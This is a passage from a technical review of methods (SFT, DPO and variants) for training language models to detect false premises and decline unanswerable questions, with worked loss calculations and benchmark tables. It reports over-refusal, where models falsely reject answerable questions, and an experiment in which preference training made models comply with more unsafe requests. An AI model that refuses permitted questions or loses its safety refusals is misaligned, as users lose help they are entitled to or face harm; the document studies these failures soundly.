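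FalseQA is better evidence that the ability is already there, because half its questions are sound and a model that rejected everything would get only 50%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 answered that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs, but correctly answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Just 256 training pairs brought the models with about 3 billion parameters or more above 70% accuracy, and the best model reached 87% with the full training set. The test questions differ from the training questions, so training can't have supplied most of the facts the models needed. However, the false premises in FalseQA are obvious to any adult, and the result may not hold for premises that only a specialist would doubt.

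Prompting is an even more direct test because it doesn't change the model. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. They also fine-tuned the same model on about 4,600 examples.

| Qwen2.5-3B | Unanswerable questions rejected | Rejected with a correct explanation | Answerable questions falsely rejected |
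| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% |

The five examples in the prompt produced more rejections and more correct explanations than SFT did. SFT was better at separating the questions to reject from the questions to answer, with fewer false rejections and more correct answers to the answerable questions (55% against 50%). Part of the rise in both rows may come from format, because the expected rejection is a boxed "I don't know", which the original model was unlikely to write.

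In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) compared answerable maths and code questions with impossible ones, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. They read each model's internal state before it had written anything and looked for a single direction, a fixed pattern of activity, that separated the two groups. Across 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the separation averaged 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing a model's state along this direction made it acknowledge impossibility more often, and pushing it the other way made it do so less often. The direction had almost nothing in common with the one behind safety refusals, including in base models with no instruction training. So a model can have both a usable signal that a question is impossible and a well-trained habit of refusing harmful requests, without any connection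 between them.

Du and Hu limit their claims to questions that break a formal rule. A model may have a similar signal for questions about an Olympic Games that never took place, but that presumably depends on whether it learned about the cancellation. On present evidence, SFT mostly brings out an ability the model already has, and the model has that ability only if it knows the relevant fact.

### Why a known fault goes unmentioned

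Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model found a fault in the question when asked to check for one, but not when simply asked the question. In about 35% of them, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. For example, it calculated how many club cards were left in a stack of 543 after someone had taken 561 and returned 111. In about 25%, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. When one question stated that quenching is the same as tempering and then asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy, GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the mistake. In about 12%, it seemed to prefer giving any helpful-looking reply over raising an objection.

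The first pattern fits a later experiment on invented premises. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school maths problems that didn't mention a price and asked for a total in dollars. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it had no financial information. When the question added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The original problem supports neither addition, but only the price can be used in the calculation. Across four models, the models objected to the useful additions 8 to 30 percentage points less often than to the useless ones. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the price can be reasonable, because a user may be setting up a hypothetical. Accepting a figure this way is more dangerous when it comes from a faulty search result.

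Models also object less when a false claim is part of a routine task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as the one in a request to summarise Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for the photoelectric effect). The models saw each premise both alone and inside a longer request with background, a required output format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the premises alone but only 10% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99% to 68%, and the most robust model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 99% to 80%.

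These drops probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. A model told not to comment is partly following instructions when it leaves the premise uncorrected. Each premise also had up to ten framings, and apparently a single uncorrected response was enough to count against the model. But a training set of bare questions contains nothing like these requests, so a model could do well on such questions after SFT and still write the Einstein summary.

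Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error even when they don't mention it. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3.5-9B processes the false claim almost identically in both settings. I would expect the same of a true claim, so this is weak evidence that the models detect the error.

Their steering experiment is more convincing. They took 134 false premises that the model had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task, and added a "correction" direction to its internal state as it wrote. The model then corrected 58% of them, although the intervention had taught it no new facts. However, steering also substantially lowered its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, from 78% to 61%.

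Even a model that writes down the fault may not act on it. In *CausalT5k*, a 2026 test of causal reasoning, five models identified the flaw in an argument in 77% to 91% of cases, but their final answers did not reflect it in roughly half of all cases.

### DeIllusionLLM: training the decision separately

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, DeIllusionLLM, turns the choice between diagnosing and answering into an explicit first step. They train it as follows:

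1. They give Qwen2.5-72B each of 14,408 training questions twice, once plainly and once with a request to check for faults, and keep both outputs.
2. They put a control token in front of each output, one meaning "diagnose" and the other "answer". Every question therefore yields two training examples.
3. They fine-tune the same model on these examples with LoRA. The loss on the control token counts in full, and they add to it the average loss over the rest of the response.
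4. They give the "answer" examples 0.6 times the weight of the "diagnose" examples.

When someone later asks the model a question, it writes one of the two control tokens and then the rest of its response. In the marathon example, a separate loss of this kind would raise the deciding token's share from less than 3% to about 85%.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on faulty questions asked plainly from 10.8% to 67.8%, without using another model's outputs. Accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed at 34%. A second version, trained on GPT-4's outputs, reached only 42.7% on the faulty questions, perhaps because GPT-4 had been worse than Qwen at finding faults when prompted to.

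Ahn and colleagues name Qwen2.5-72B as the only model they fine-tuned, so the GPT-distilled and self-distilled versions should differ only in whose outputs they learned from. The two versions' scores on causal-judgement questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, make this doubtful. The self-distilled version scored 42%, while the GPT-distilled version scored 69%, almost exactly the same as GPT-4. Training on faulty science questions would hardly raise Qwen's score that much, so the GPT-distilled version may be a fine-tuned GPT model.

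A more serious weakness is that the training data don't teach the model which questions to diagnose. Both control tokens are correct for every training question, and none of the questions are sound. With a weight of 1 for "diagnose" and 0.6 for the other token, the control token's loss is lowest when the model chooses "diagnose" with a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%, whatever the question. A model that fitted the data perfectly would diagnose sound and faulty questions at the same rate.

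The GPT-distilled version did better, choosing "diagnose" on 54% of the FaultyScience questions, 32% of the BBH questions and 20% of the GPQA questions. It may have recognised which questions were faulty, or it may have reacted to their form, since BBH and GPQA are multiple-choice and about 90% of FaultyScience is open-ended. The control token didn't always determine the type of response. On BBH, most responses that began with "diagnose" went on to answer the question, while some that began with "answer" turned into diagnoses. Overall, about 13% of the responses to these ordinary BBH questions were diagnoses, compared with none on GPQA. Ahn and colleagues give no such breakdown for the self-distilled version, which has the better headline score.

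Some of the remaining errors are also debatable. One question asks how many swimming pools could be filled with the water a giraffe drinks in ten years. The model said it was assuming a pool of 200,000 litres and answered about 0.9. Ahn and colleagues count this as a failure because the question doesn't give the size of a pool, but many users would prefer that reply to a rejection.

In the one case Madiraju tried, prompting a model to decide how to handle a question was no substitute for training it to do so. Madiraju prompted a small Gemma model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled "reject" fell from 30% to 5%.

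### Detecting, correcting, then answering

It is often clear what the user meant to ask in a misleading question, and the most helpful response is then to correct the mistake and answer the intended question. *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) trains models to do this in three stages. The model first learns to label questions as misleading or not, then to correct the misleading ones, and finally to answer the corrected questions. Each stage continues training the model from the previous stage.

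The training data consist of 4,000 questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 4,000 misleading versions written by a larger Qwen model. Each misleading version had to stay close to the original wording and make a model answer wrongly more than half the time. For example, one original question asks when a company developed a "high strength" synthetic fibre (Kevlar, in 1965). Changing "high" to "low" passed the test because it produced two wrong answers in three attempts. Another version, which changed a company name in the question, was rejected because it produced no wrong answers.

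This filter selects for difficulty but doesn't check that the new question contains a mistake. In one published sample, the "misleading" version only adds that a stadium in Atlanta is in the United States, which is true.

The next table shows accuracy on the misleading version of HaluEval. The models receive a background passage and judge whether an answer is hallucinated, so guessing would score about 50%.

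| Model | Original | Plain SFT | Three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 48.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3% | 60.7% | 71.3% |

Training in three stages clearly beat plain SFT on the same questions, except perhaps for the smallest model, which ended up barely above chance. Llama 3 8B gained most in the first stage. It went from 49.6% to 62.1% after learning to detect misleading questions, to 63.0% after learning to correct them, and to 66.9% after learning to answer. This fits how the loss is calculated, because the target in the detection stage is a single "yes" or "no", so the loss falls entirely on that decision instead of being spread over a long response. Llama 3.2 3B fits less well, because it gained about 2 points in the first stage and almost 4 in the last. The three-stage models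 also received labels and corrected questions that plain SFT doesn't supply, which may explain part of their lead.

The background passage makes the task easier than most of what a chatbot handles, because the model can find the mistake by comparing the question with the passage instead of relying on memory. Not every faulty question has a corrected version. Someone who asks about Malcolm Smith's award in an "England football game" evidently means the Super Bowl, but the 1916 marathon has no obvious substitute.

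### Are the learned rejections brittle?

Critics argue that SFT teaches models to give a stock refusal in familiar situations, and that this behaviour fails when the topic or wording changes. Zhai and colleagues call such training "templated and brittle". *KARL* (2026) also argues that SFT makes models memorise refusal patterns, reject harmless questions and generalise poorly. Both papers propose reinforcement learning instead, and base their criticism mainly on earlier studies.

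Zhai and colleagues' own results don't settle the matter. Their SFT model rejected far more unanswerable questions than the original without rejecting more answerable ones, but the test questions came largely from the same sources as the training questions. On the two benchmarks that were new to the models, they report results only for the version trained with reinforcement learning. When they extended SFT with reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-V3, the model rejected 78% of unanswerable questions, but false rejections rose to 24% and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 55% to 47%.

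FalseQA provides more direct evidence for the objection. After training on its question pairs, Hu and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model wrongly called 12.6% of ordinary science questions "tricky", and its answers to them became much worse. Adding a few ordinary questions to the training data cut the false rejections to 1.4% and restored most of the lost quality, while accuracy on FalseQA barely changed. In this case, the problem was the narrow training set.

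R-Tuning, from the same year, seems to show that rejection transfers well. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" after the answers it had got right and "I am unsure" after the correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Although all the training questions had known answers, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model then expressed uncertainty on 96% of FalseQA's false-premise questions, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

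Like the FaultyScience results, that rejection rate covers only the faulty questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model rejected their sound counterparts, so it may have become unsure about everything unfamiliar. Their other tests on new subject areas measured whether the models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and the results were mixed. On one dataset, R-Tuning scored 77 against ordinary fine-tuning's 64 with the 13-billion-parameter model, but 75 against 78 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

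Results from the three-stage method suggest that the choice of targets matters too. The method raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy at spotting hallucinations in summaries from 51.5% to 68.1%, although its training data contained no summaries. Plain SFT on the same questions raised accuracy only to 54.2%. Both methods are forms of SFT, so SFT does not inevitably transfer poorly.

Research on other tasks suggests the same. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise came from training with one fixed instruction template. Models trained with varied instructions handled new ones well. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples also helped them with harder problems, and they then matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning. These experiments didn't involve unanswerable questions, but a developer can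 easily apply the remedy to them by varying the wording of questions and rejections, and by placing some false premises inside routine tasks like the Einstein summary.

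## How does direct preference optimisation use the chosen and rejected responses?

SFT makes bad responses less probable only indirectly, by making good ones more probable. If a model tends to invent a date for Edgar Greenwood's Atlantic crossing, SFT has no training signal aimed at that invented date. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both responses in a pair at once, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

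*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older approach, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO has the same aim but uses a single loss.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose that a function *r*(*x*, *y*) gives a reward to each response *y* to a question *x*. A model trained only to maximise this reward could end up repeating one high-scoring response, or drift into odd text that the function scores wrongly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. If P is the model in training and P₀ is the reference model, the aim is to maximise the average of

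*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [P(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y* | *x*)]

over the responses that P generates. The average of the logarithm, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β (beta) controls how much it counts.

The best model for this aim has a simple form:

P(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(*x*) rescales the results so they add up to 1. No model does better than this target distribution, because the quantity to be maximised equals β log Z(*x*) minus β times the divergence of P from the target. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when P matches the target exactly.

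Suppose the reference model rejects the Greenwood question 10% of the time and invents a date 90% of the time, and the reward is 0.3 for rejecting and 0 for inventing a date. With β = 0.1, the factor for rejecting is e³, or about 20, and the best model rejects the question 69% of the time. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.35, and the best model rejects it 13% of the time.

Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

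*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [P(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*)

Apart from the last term, a response's reward now depends only on how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model. The last term is a problem because Z(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

Comparing two responses removes it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, says that a judge prefers the chosen response *y*⁺ to the rejected response *y*⁻ with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. Since Z(*x*) depends only on the question, it is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is the margin:

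*m* = β log [P(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [P(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so the DPO loss for one pair is

*L* = −log σ(*m*)

The Bradley–Terry model does not fit this topic well. It describes judges who sometimes disagree, but developers usually label pairs about unanswerable questions by a rule under which a rejection always beats an invented date. A preference that never varies implies an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling however large the difference grows, and the pull towards the reference model weakens considerably. IPO, a variant summarised in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), uses a squared loss to stop the difference growing without limit.

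### One pair, worked through

This example uses the Greenwood question and β = 0.1, a common value. The chosen response is "I don't know of an Edgar Greenwood who crossed the Atlantic", and the rejected response is "Edgar Greenwood crossed the Atlantic in June 1927". A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so any particular wording has a very low log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −12. The rejected response, with its invented date, is then about 3,000 times more probable than the chosen one.

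| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | −20 | −12 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response rises | −15 | −18 | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| Both responses fall | −25 | −28 | 1.1 | 0.287 |

The loss starts at 0.693, the negative logarithm of one half, because the model and the reference model are still identical. If training goes as intended, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 6, for a margin of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. But the margin and the loss are exactly the same if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 16, even though the chosen response is then about 150 times less probable than before training.

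The gradient shows how each training step changes the model:

∇*L* = −β σ(−*m*) [∇ log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − ∇ log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

Each step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The weight on both pushes is β σ(−*m*), which is 0.05 at the start and 0.025 once the margin reaches 1.1. If the margin had fallen to −1.1 instead, the weight would be 0.075. DPO thus concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly and gives less weight to those it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate. The drawback is that mislabelled pairs also get extra weight, because their margins tend to stay low.

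"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. If the log-probabilities in the example moved to −18 for the rejection and −13 for the invented date, the margin would be 0.3 and the loss would fall to 0.554, although the invented date would still be about 150 times more probable. The loss can therefore fall without the model starting to reject the question, so developers have to check its responses.

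### Why the chosen response can become less probable

The case in the last row of the table often occurs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the log-probabilities of both responses falling in a model with 410 million parameters, even as the margin between them grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses also became less probable on test questions, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

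The chosen response's probability can fall during training even though every step pushes it up. The two responses share most of the model's parameters, and often many of their words, so the push against the rejected response can lower the chosen response's probability too. The loss also leaves more room for the downward push, because the chosen response's probability can't rise above 1, while the rejected response's can keep halving forever. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero just by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response.

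The lost probability has to go to other responses. For the Greenwood question, DPO's loss is the same whether that probability goes to a differently worded rejection, which would be harmless, or to "Greenwood sailed in 1931", which would be no better than the response that training suppressed.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can make a response with the opposite meaning more likely. They trained models on a single question with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. They argue that training moves the model along the difference between the two words' internal representations. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much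 of it, and what is left may point towards "Yes".

In one experiment, researchers used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request they sampled two responses from the model and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training had lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and compliant responses had become more likely.

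This experiment concerned safety refusals, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to safety. It suggests that the Greenwood pair is one of the safer ones, because it sets a rejection against a made-up answer. Training the model to prefer "The 1916 Games were cancelled, so nobody won" to "I don't know who won" would be riskier. That ranking is right, but the two responses have a lot in common, so DPO could conceivably shift probability from both of them to a made-up winner. Developers who want the model to correct premises, not just admit ignorance, may do better to teach this through SFT and keep DPO for pairs that set a rejection against a hallucination.

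### Keeping the chosen response probable

One remedy is to remove the pairs that make chosen responses less probable. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its two responses are in the model's internal representations. The score predicted which groups of pairs would cause the problem, whereas counting the differences in wording did not. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data, but discarding 95% of the pairs wastes a lot of work if each one took effort to make.

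A more common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response:

*L* = *L*(DPO) + α × *L*(SFT)

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), an early attempt to train a model to say when it doesn't know an answer, added this term because with the DPO loss alone, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the standard sentence for admitting ignorance. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that chosen responses largely kept their probability with such a term, but it includes no run without the term for comparison. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering the pairs did.

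Choosing α is difficult. In the worked example, DPO raises the probability of the chosen response with a weight of 0.05 at the start, and this weight shrinks as the margin grows. An SFT term with α = 1 has a constant weight of 1, so it is 20 times as strong as DPO at the start and 40 times as strong at a margin of 1.1. Cho and colleagues conclude that the SFT term can dominate training and move the model far from the reference model. Their calculation sums the SFT loss over the response's tokens. If a developer averages the loss instead, the weight for a 20-token response drops to 0.05, the same as DPO's at the start, so a value of α means little unless the reader knows whether the loss was summed or averaged.

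Cho and colleagues' own remedy, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), limits what training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's current probability in the margin with a mixture:

λ P(*y*⁻ | *x*) + (1 − λ) P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture is always at least half of the reference probability. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen response.

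BDPO distinguishes the two outcomes that DPO treats as equal. If the log-probabilities in the Greenwood example go to −15 and −18, the BDPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.449. If they go to −25 and −28, it rises to 0.93, so training on this pair would discourage that outcome. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ (here one half) of its original probability. However, the proof covers training on a single pair with a loss that falls at every step. With thousands of pairs, a step that lowers the average loss can still make one chosen response much less probable.

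The practical gains from BDPO are modest so far. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 with BDPO, 73.5 with DPO plus an SFT term, and 72.7 with plain DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Cho and colleagues tested instruction-following and mathematics, not unanswerable questions. Bounding the downward push might also weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected responses is part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

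### Why SFT comes first

The formula for the best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. A response that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare one needs a large reward to become common. With β = 0.1, raising the rejection rate on a question from 0.1% to 50% takes a reward lead of 0.69, but raising it from 20% to 50% takes only 0.14. Phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance before Microsoft trained it to, so DPO alone would have had to start from a rate near zero. SFT first makes the model reject questions fairly often, and DPO can then adjust which questions it rejects.

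A model that sometimes rejects questions can also generate the responses for its own preference pairs. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* used half of its data for SFT, then built preference pairs from the resulting model's responses to the other half. The original Llama 2 chat model hardly ever produced responses admitting ignorance, so sampling from it would have yielded many wrong answers but few admissions to pair with them.

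The SFT model normally also serves as the reference model. The penalty in DPO then keeps the model being trained close to one that already rejects some faulty questions, instead of one that invents dates. Rafailov and colleagues also want the reference model to resemble the model that produced the responses in the pairs. If the model that produced them isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

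SFT also teaches format better than DPO does. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, models had to write their reasoning and then a final answer, each inside its own markers. Without SFT, DPO did not get them to do this consistently, even with extra preference pairs about the format.

None of this stops chosen responses from losing probability. Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments began with SFT on the preferred words, and those words still became less probable. SFT may still affect where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland, as summarised in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, report that lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on the token that is already most probable at each position. If a model's most probable opening without SFT is "Edgar Greenwood crossed", that opening, or one much like it, could become more probable. After good SFT, the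 most probable opening should be "I don't know", and the same effect would do little harm.

### Why Phi-4 uses only five tokens

For the Greenwood question, a five-token pair would compare roughly "I don't know of an" with "Edgar Greenwood crossed the Atlantic". Microsoft doesn't explain why it uses five tokens, but it argues elsewhere in its account of Phi-4 that the signal should come from the first tokens after two texts diverge, because comparing later tokens means little.

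With complete responses, DPO can increase the margin in unhelpful ways. If the rejected response goes on to say that Greenwood sailed from Liverpool on the *Mauretania*, DPO can lower the loss by making "Liverpool" and "*Mauretania*" less probable. The model could still begin by accepting that the crossing took place, then name another port and ship. When both responses end after five tokens, DPO can lower the loss only by changing how the response begins, which is usually where the model rejects or accepts the question.

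*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) offers some support from general chatbot training. It cut the responses in a large preference dataset to 25–50% of their length and found that DPO worked about as well as with the full responses. But even a quarter of a typical response is much longer than five tokens, and most of the pairs did not involve rejecting questions.

Five tokens are too few to teach the model to explain what is wrong with a question, so SFT has to do that. They are also too few to catch a response such as "I'm not completely sure, but Greenwood crossed in 1927", which begins like an admission of ignorance but then gives a hallucinated answer.

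Shortening the responses also causes a problem for trivia questions that Phi-4 answers correctly only some of the time, each of which yields two pairs. If the correct answer (chosen in one pair) and the wrong answer (rejected in the other) both begin "Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic", one shortened pair trains the model to start this way and the other trains it not to. Their effects would roughly cancel, leaving the model about as it was after SFT. Answers that begin with the date would avoid this conflict.

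### When the model learns to be brief

Complete responses bring back the problem of length: if the chosen responses tend to be shorter, DPO teaches the model to be brief.

Length matters so much partly because the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen response is a 10-token rejection and the rejected response is a 300-token hallucination. If each of the 300 tokens becomes just 3% less probable, the log-probability of the hallucination falls by about 9, which adds 0.9 to the margin at β = 0.1. For the rejection to add as much, each of its tokens would have to become about two and a half times as probable. Making long text slightly less probable everywhere is the easier change, and the model can do it without learning anything about Edgar Greenwood.

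To reduce the problem, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* samples 10 responses to each question and measures each one's factual precision, the share of its claims that a search supports. Besides its 10% limit on the difference in length, it requires the chosen response's precision to be more than 0.1 higher than the rejected response's, so that the pair gives a clear signal about accuracy.

For each question, the method keeps the pair with the largest difference in precision among those that pass both filters. It drops the question if no pair passes. About 3,700 of 4,000 questions remained.

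The filters seem to have worked. SFT and DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, and its answers contained slightly more correct facts than before. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred these answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% after SFT alone. Matching the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses stopped the model from becoming more accurate by writing less, but it didn't keep the answers helpful, because the pairs weren't chosen for helpfulness.

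### False statements inside chosen responses

DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen response, including any mistakes in it. For example, a response might correctly state that the 1916 Olympics never took place but wrongly blame an influenza epidemic. A judge that checks only whether the response rejects the question would approve it.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found this kind of harm in reinforcement learning, though they did not test preference pairs. They trained six open models with GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a question and rewards those with the right final answer. The reward applies to the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning. In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked false statements from rewarded responses 4.8 percentage points more often than before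 training, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. When "none of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.2 points less often. The results were almost the same when the model had retracted the false statement later in its reasoning.

DPO might cause less of this, since it also lowers the probability of the false statements in rejected responses, but this is a guess. Checking every claim in a chosen response, not just whether it rejects the question, would reduce the risk under either method.

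## How much does a preference stage add to supervised fine-tuning alone?

SFT alone can make a model reject nearly every unanswerable question in a test. Adding a preference stage seems to help mainly by reducing the number of answerable questions the model wrongly rejects. That conclusion rests largely on one experiment. The size of the benefit is uncertain because none of the studies below compares SFT alone, DPO alone and the two in sequence using the same model and questions.

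### Phi-4, stage by stage

Phi-4 went through SFT and then two rounds of DPO. Abdin and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, such as the winning margin in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. Small models can answer only 5–10% of them. Phi-4 declined more of these questions as post-training went on, and Microsoft reports that hallucinations fell greatly.

Its benchmark score fell too. The base model scored above 5.4%, the model after SFT 3.7%, and the final model 3.0%. The score is an F1, but a different one from the F1 for rejections. It combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted, it works out as

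F1 = 2*c*/(1 + *a*)

Microsoft illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The last column adds the net score that a benchmark like AA-Omniscience would give them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0% | −88 |
| Usually declines | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7% | 0 |

(Microsoft gives the second F1 as 5.6%.) The second model scores lower even though it gives 3 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 94, and some of the correct answers it lost were lucky guesses. Under the formula, reducing *a* from 1 to almost 0 can at most double the F1, so a model that loses half its correct answers can't score higher, however many wrong answers it avoids.

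Most of Phi-4's fall in F1 came with SFT, but F1 is too poor a measure to show whether SFT had most of the effect. With a final F1 of 3.0%, the model could have answered anywhere from 1.5% to 3.0% of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted.

The comparison between stages is also confounded. Pairs about ignorance were a small part of the DPO data, and the two rounds of DPO changed much more than how the model handles ignorance. The GPQA score, for example, rose from 47% to 56%. Microsoft does not report results for a model given more SFT instead of DPO, so some of the change may come from extra training of any kind.

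SimpleQA also contains ordinary answerable questions, so it can't show whether Phi-4 learned to reject faulty ones. Microsoft lists as a weakness that the finished model sometimes makes up a biography when asked "Who is X?", where X is a plausible but unknown name. The bogus questions about people like Edgar Greenwood were meant to prevent this.

### What happens without the DPO loss

The most informative experiment concerns chatbots that answer from retrieved passages. Such a chatbot can draw on its own memory or the passages, and should decline to answer only if neither contains the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted trivia questions into four groups, according to whether the answer was in only the model's memory, only the passages, both or neither. It counted the answer as in the model's memory if the model answered correctly often enough without any passages,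 and used GPT-4o to judge whether the passages contained the answer.

Sun and colleagues then built 10,000 preference pairs. Where at least one source had the answer, the chosen response was the correct answer, and the rejected response was "I don't know" or, in two of the three groups, sometimes a wrong answer. Where neither source had it, the chosen response was a fixed sentence admitting ignorance. The rejected responses for these questions included both wrong answers and the correct one, because they think rewarding a correct answer without evidence would encourage guessing. Phi-4's rules instead rank a correct answer above a refusal whenever the model sometimes finds that answer.

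The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to cope with unreliable passages, but whose responses never included "I don't know" or an equivalent. Sun and colleagues trained it with three losses at once: DPO, SFT on the chosen responses, and a small extra loss for predicting which of the four groups a question belonged to. They then left out one loss at a time and tested each version on 3,000 questions.

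| Training | Rightly rejected | Falsely rejected | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three losses | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| All three losses | 65% | 21% | 64% |
| Without DPO | 79% | 54% | 39% |
| Without SFT | 4% | 1% | 55% |

The first column of results covers the roughly one-third of test questions that neither source could answer, and the other two columns cover the rest. The original paper does not report false rejection rates, so they are derived here from its precision and recall figures.

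Without DPO, the model rejected more than half of the answerable questions. Adding DPO lowered the rate of correct rejections by 14 percentage points and the rate of false rejections by 33. The drop in rejections makes sense, because only DPO presents "I don't know" as a worse response to an answerable question.

DPO without SFT failed almost completely. The model hardly ever admitted ignorance, and its answers became worse than before training. Sun and colleagues had included the SFT loss because they noticed that DPO mostly lowered the probability of rejected responses without raising that of chosen ones, the same problem that Razin and colleagues studied.

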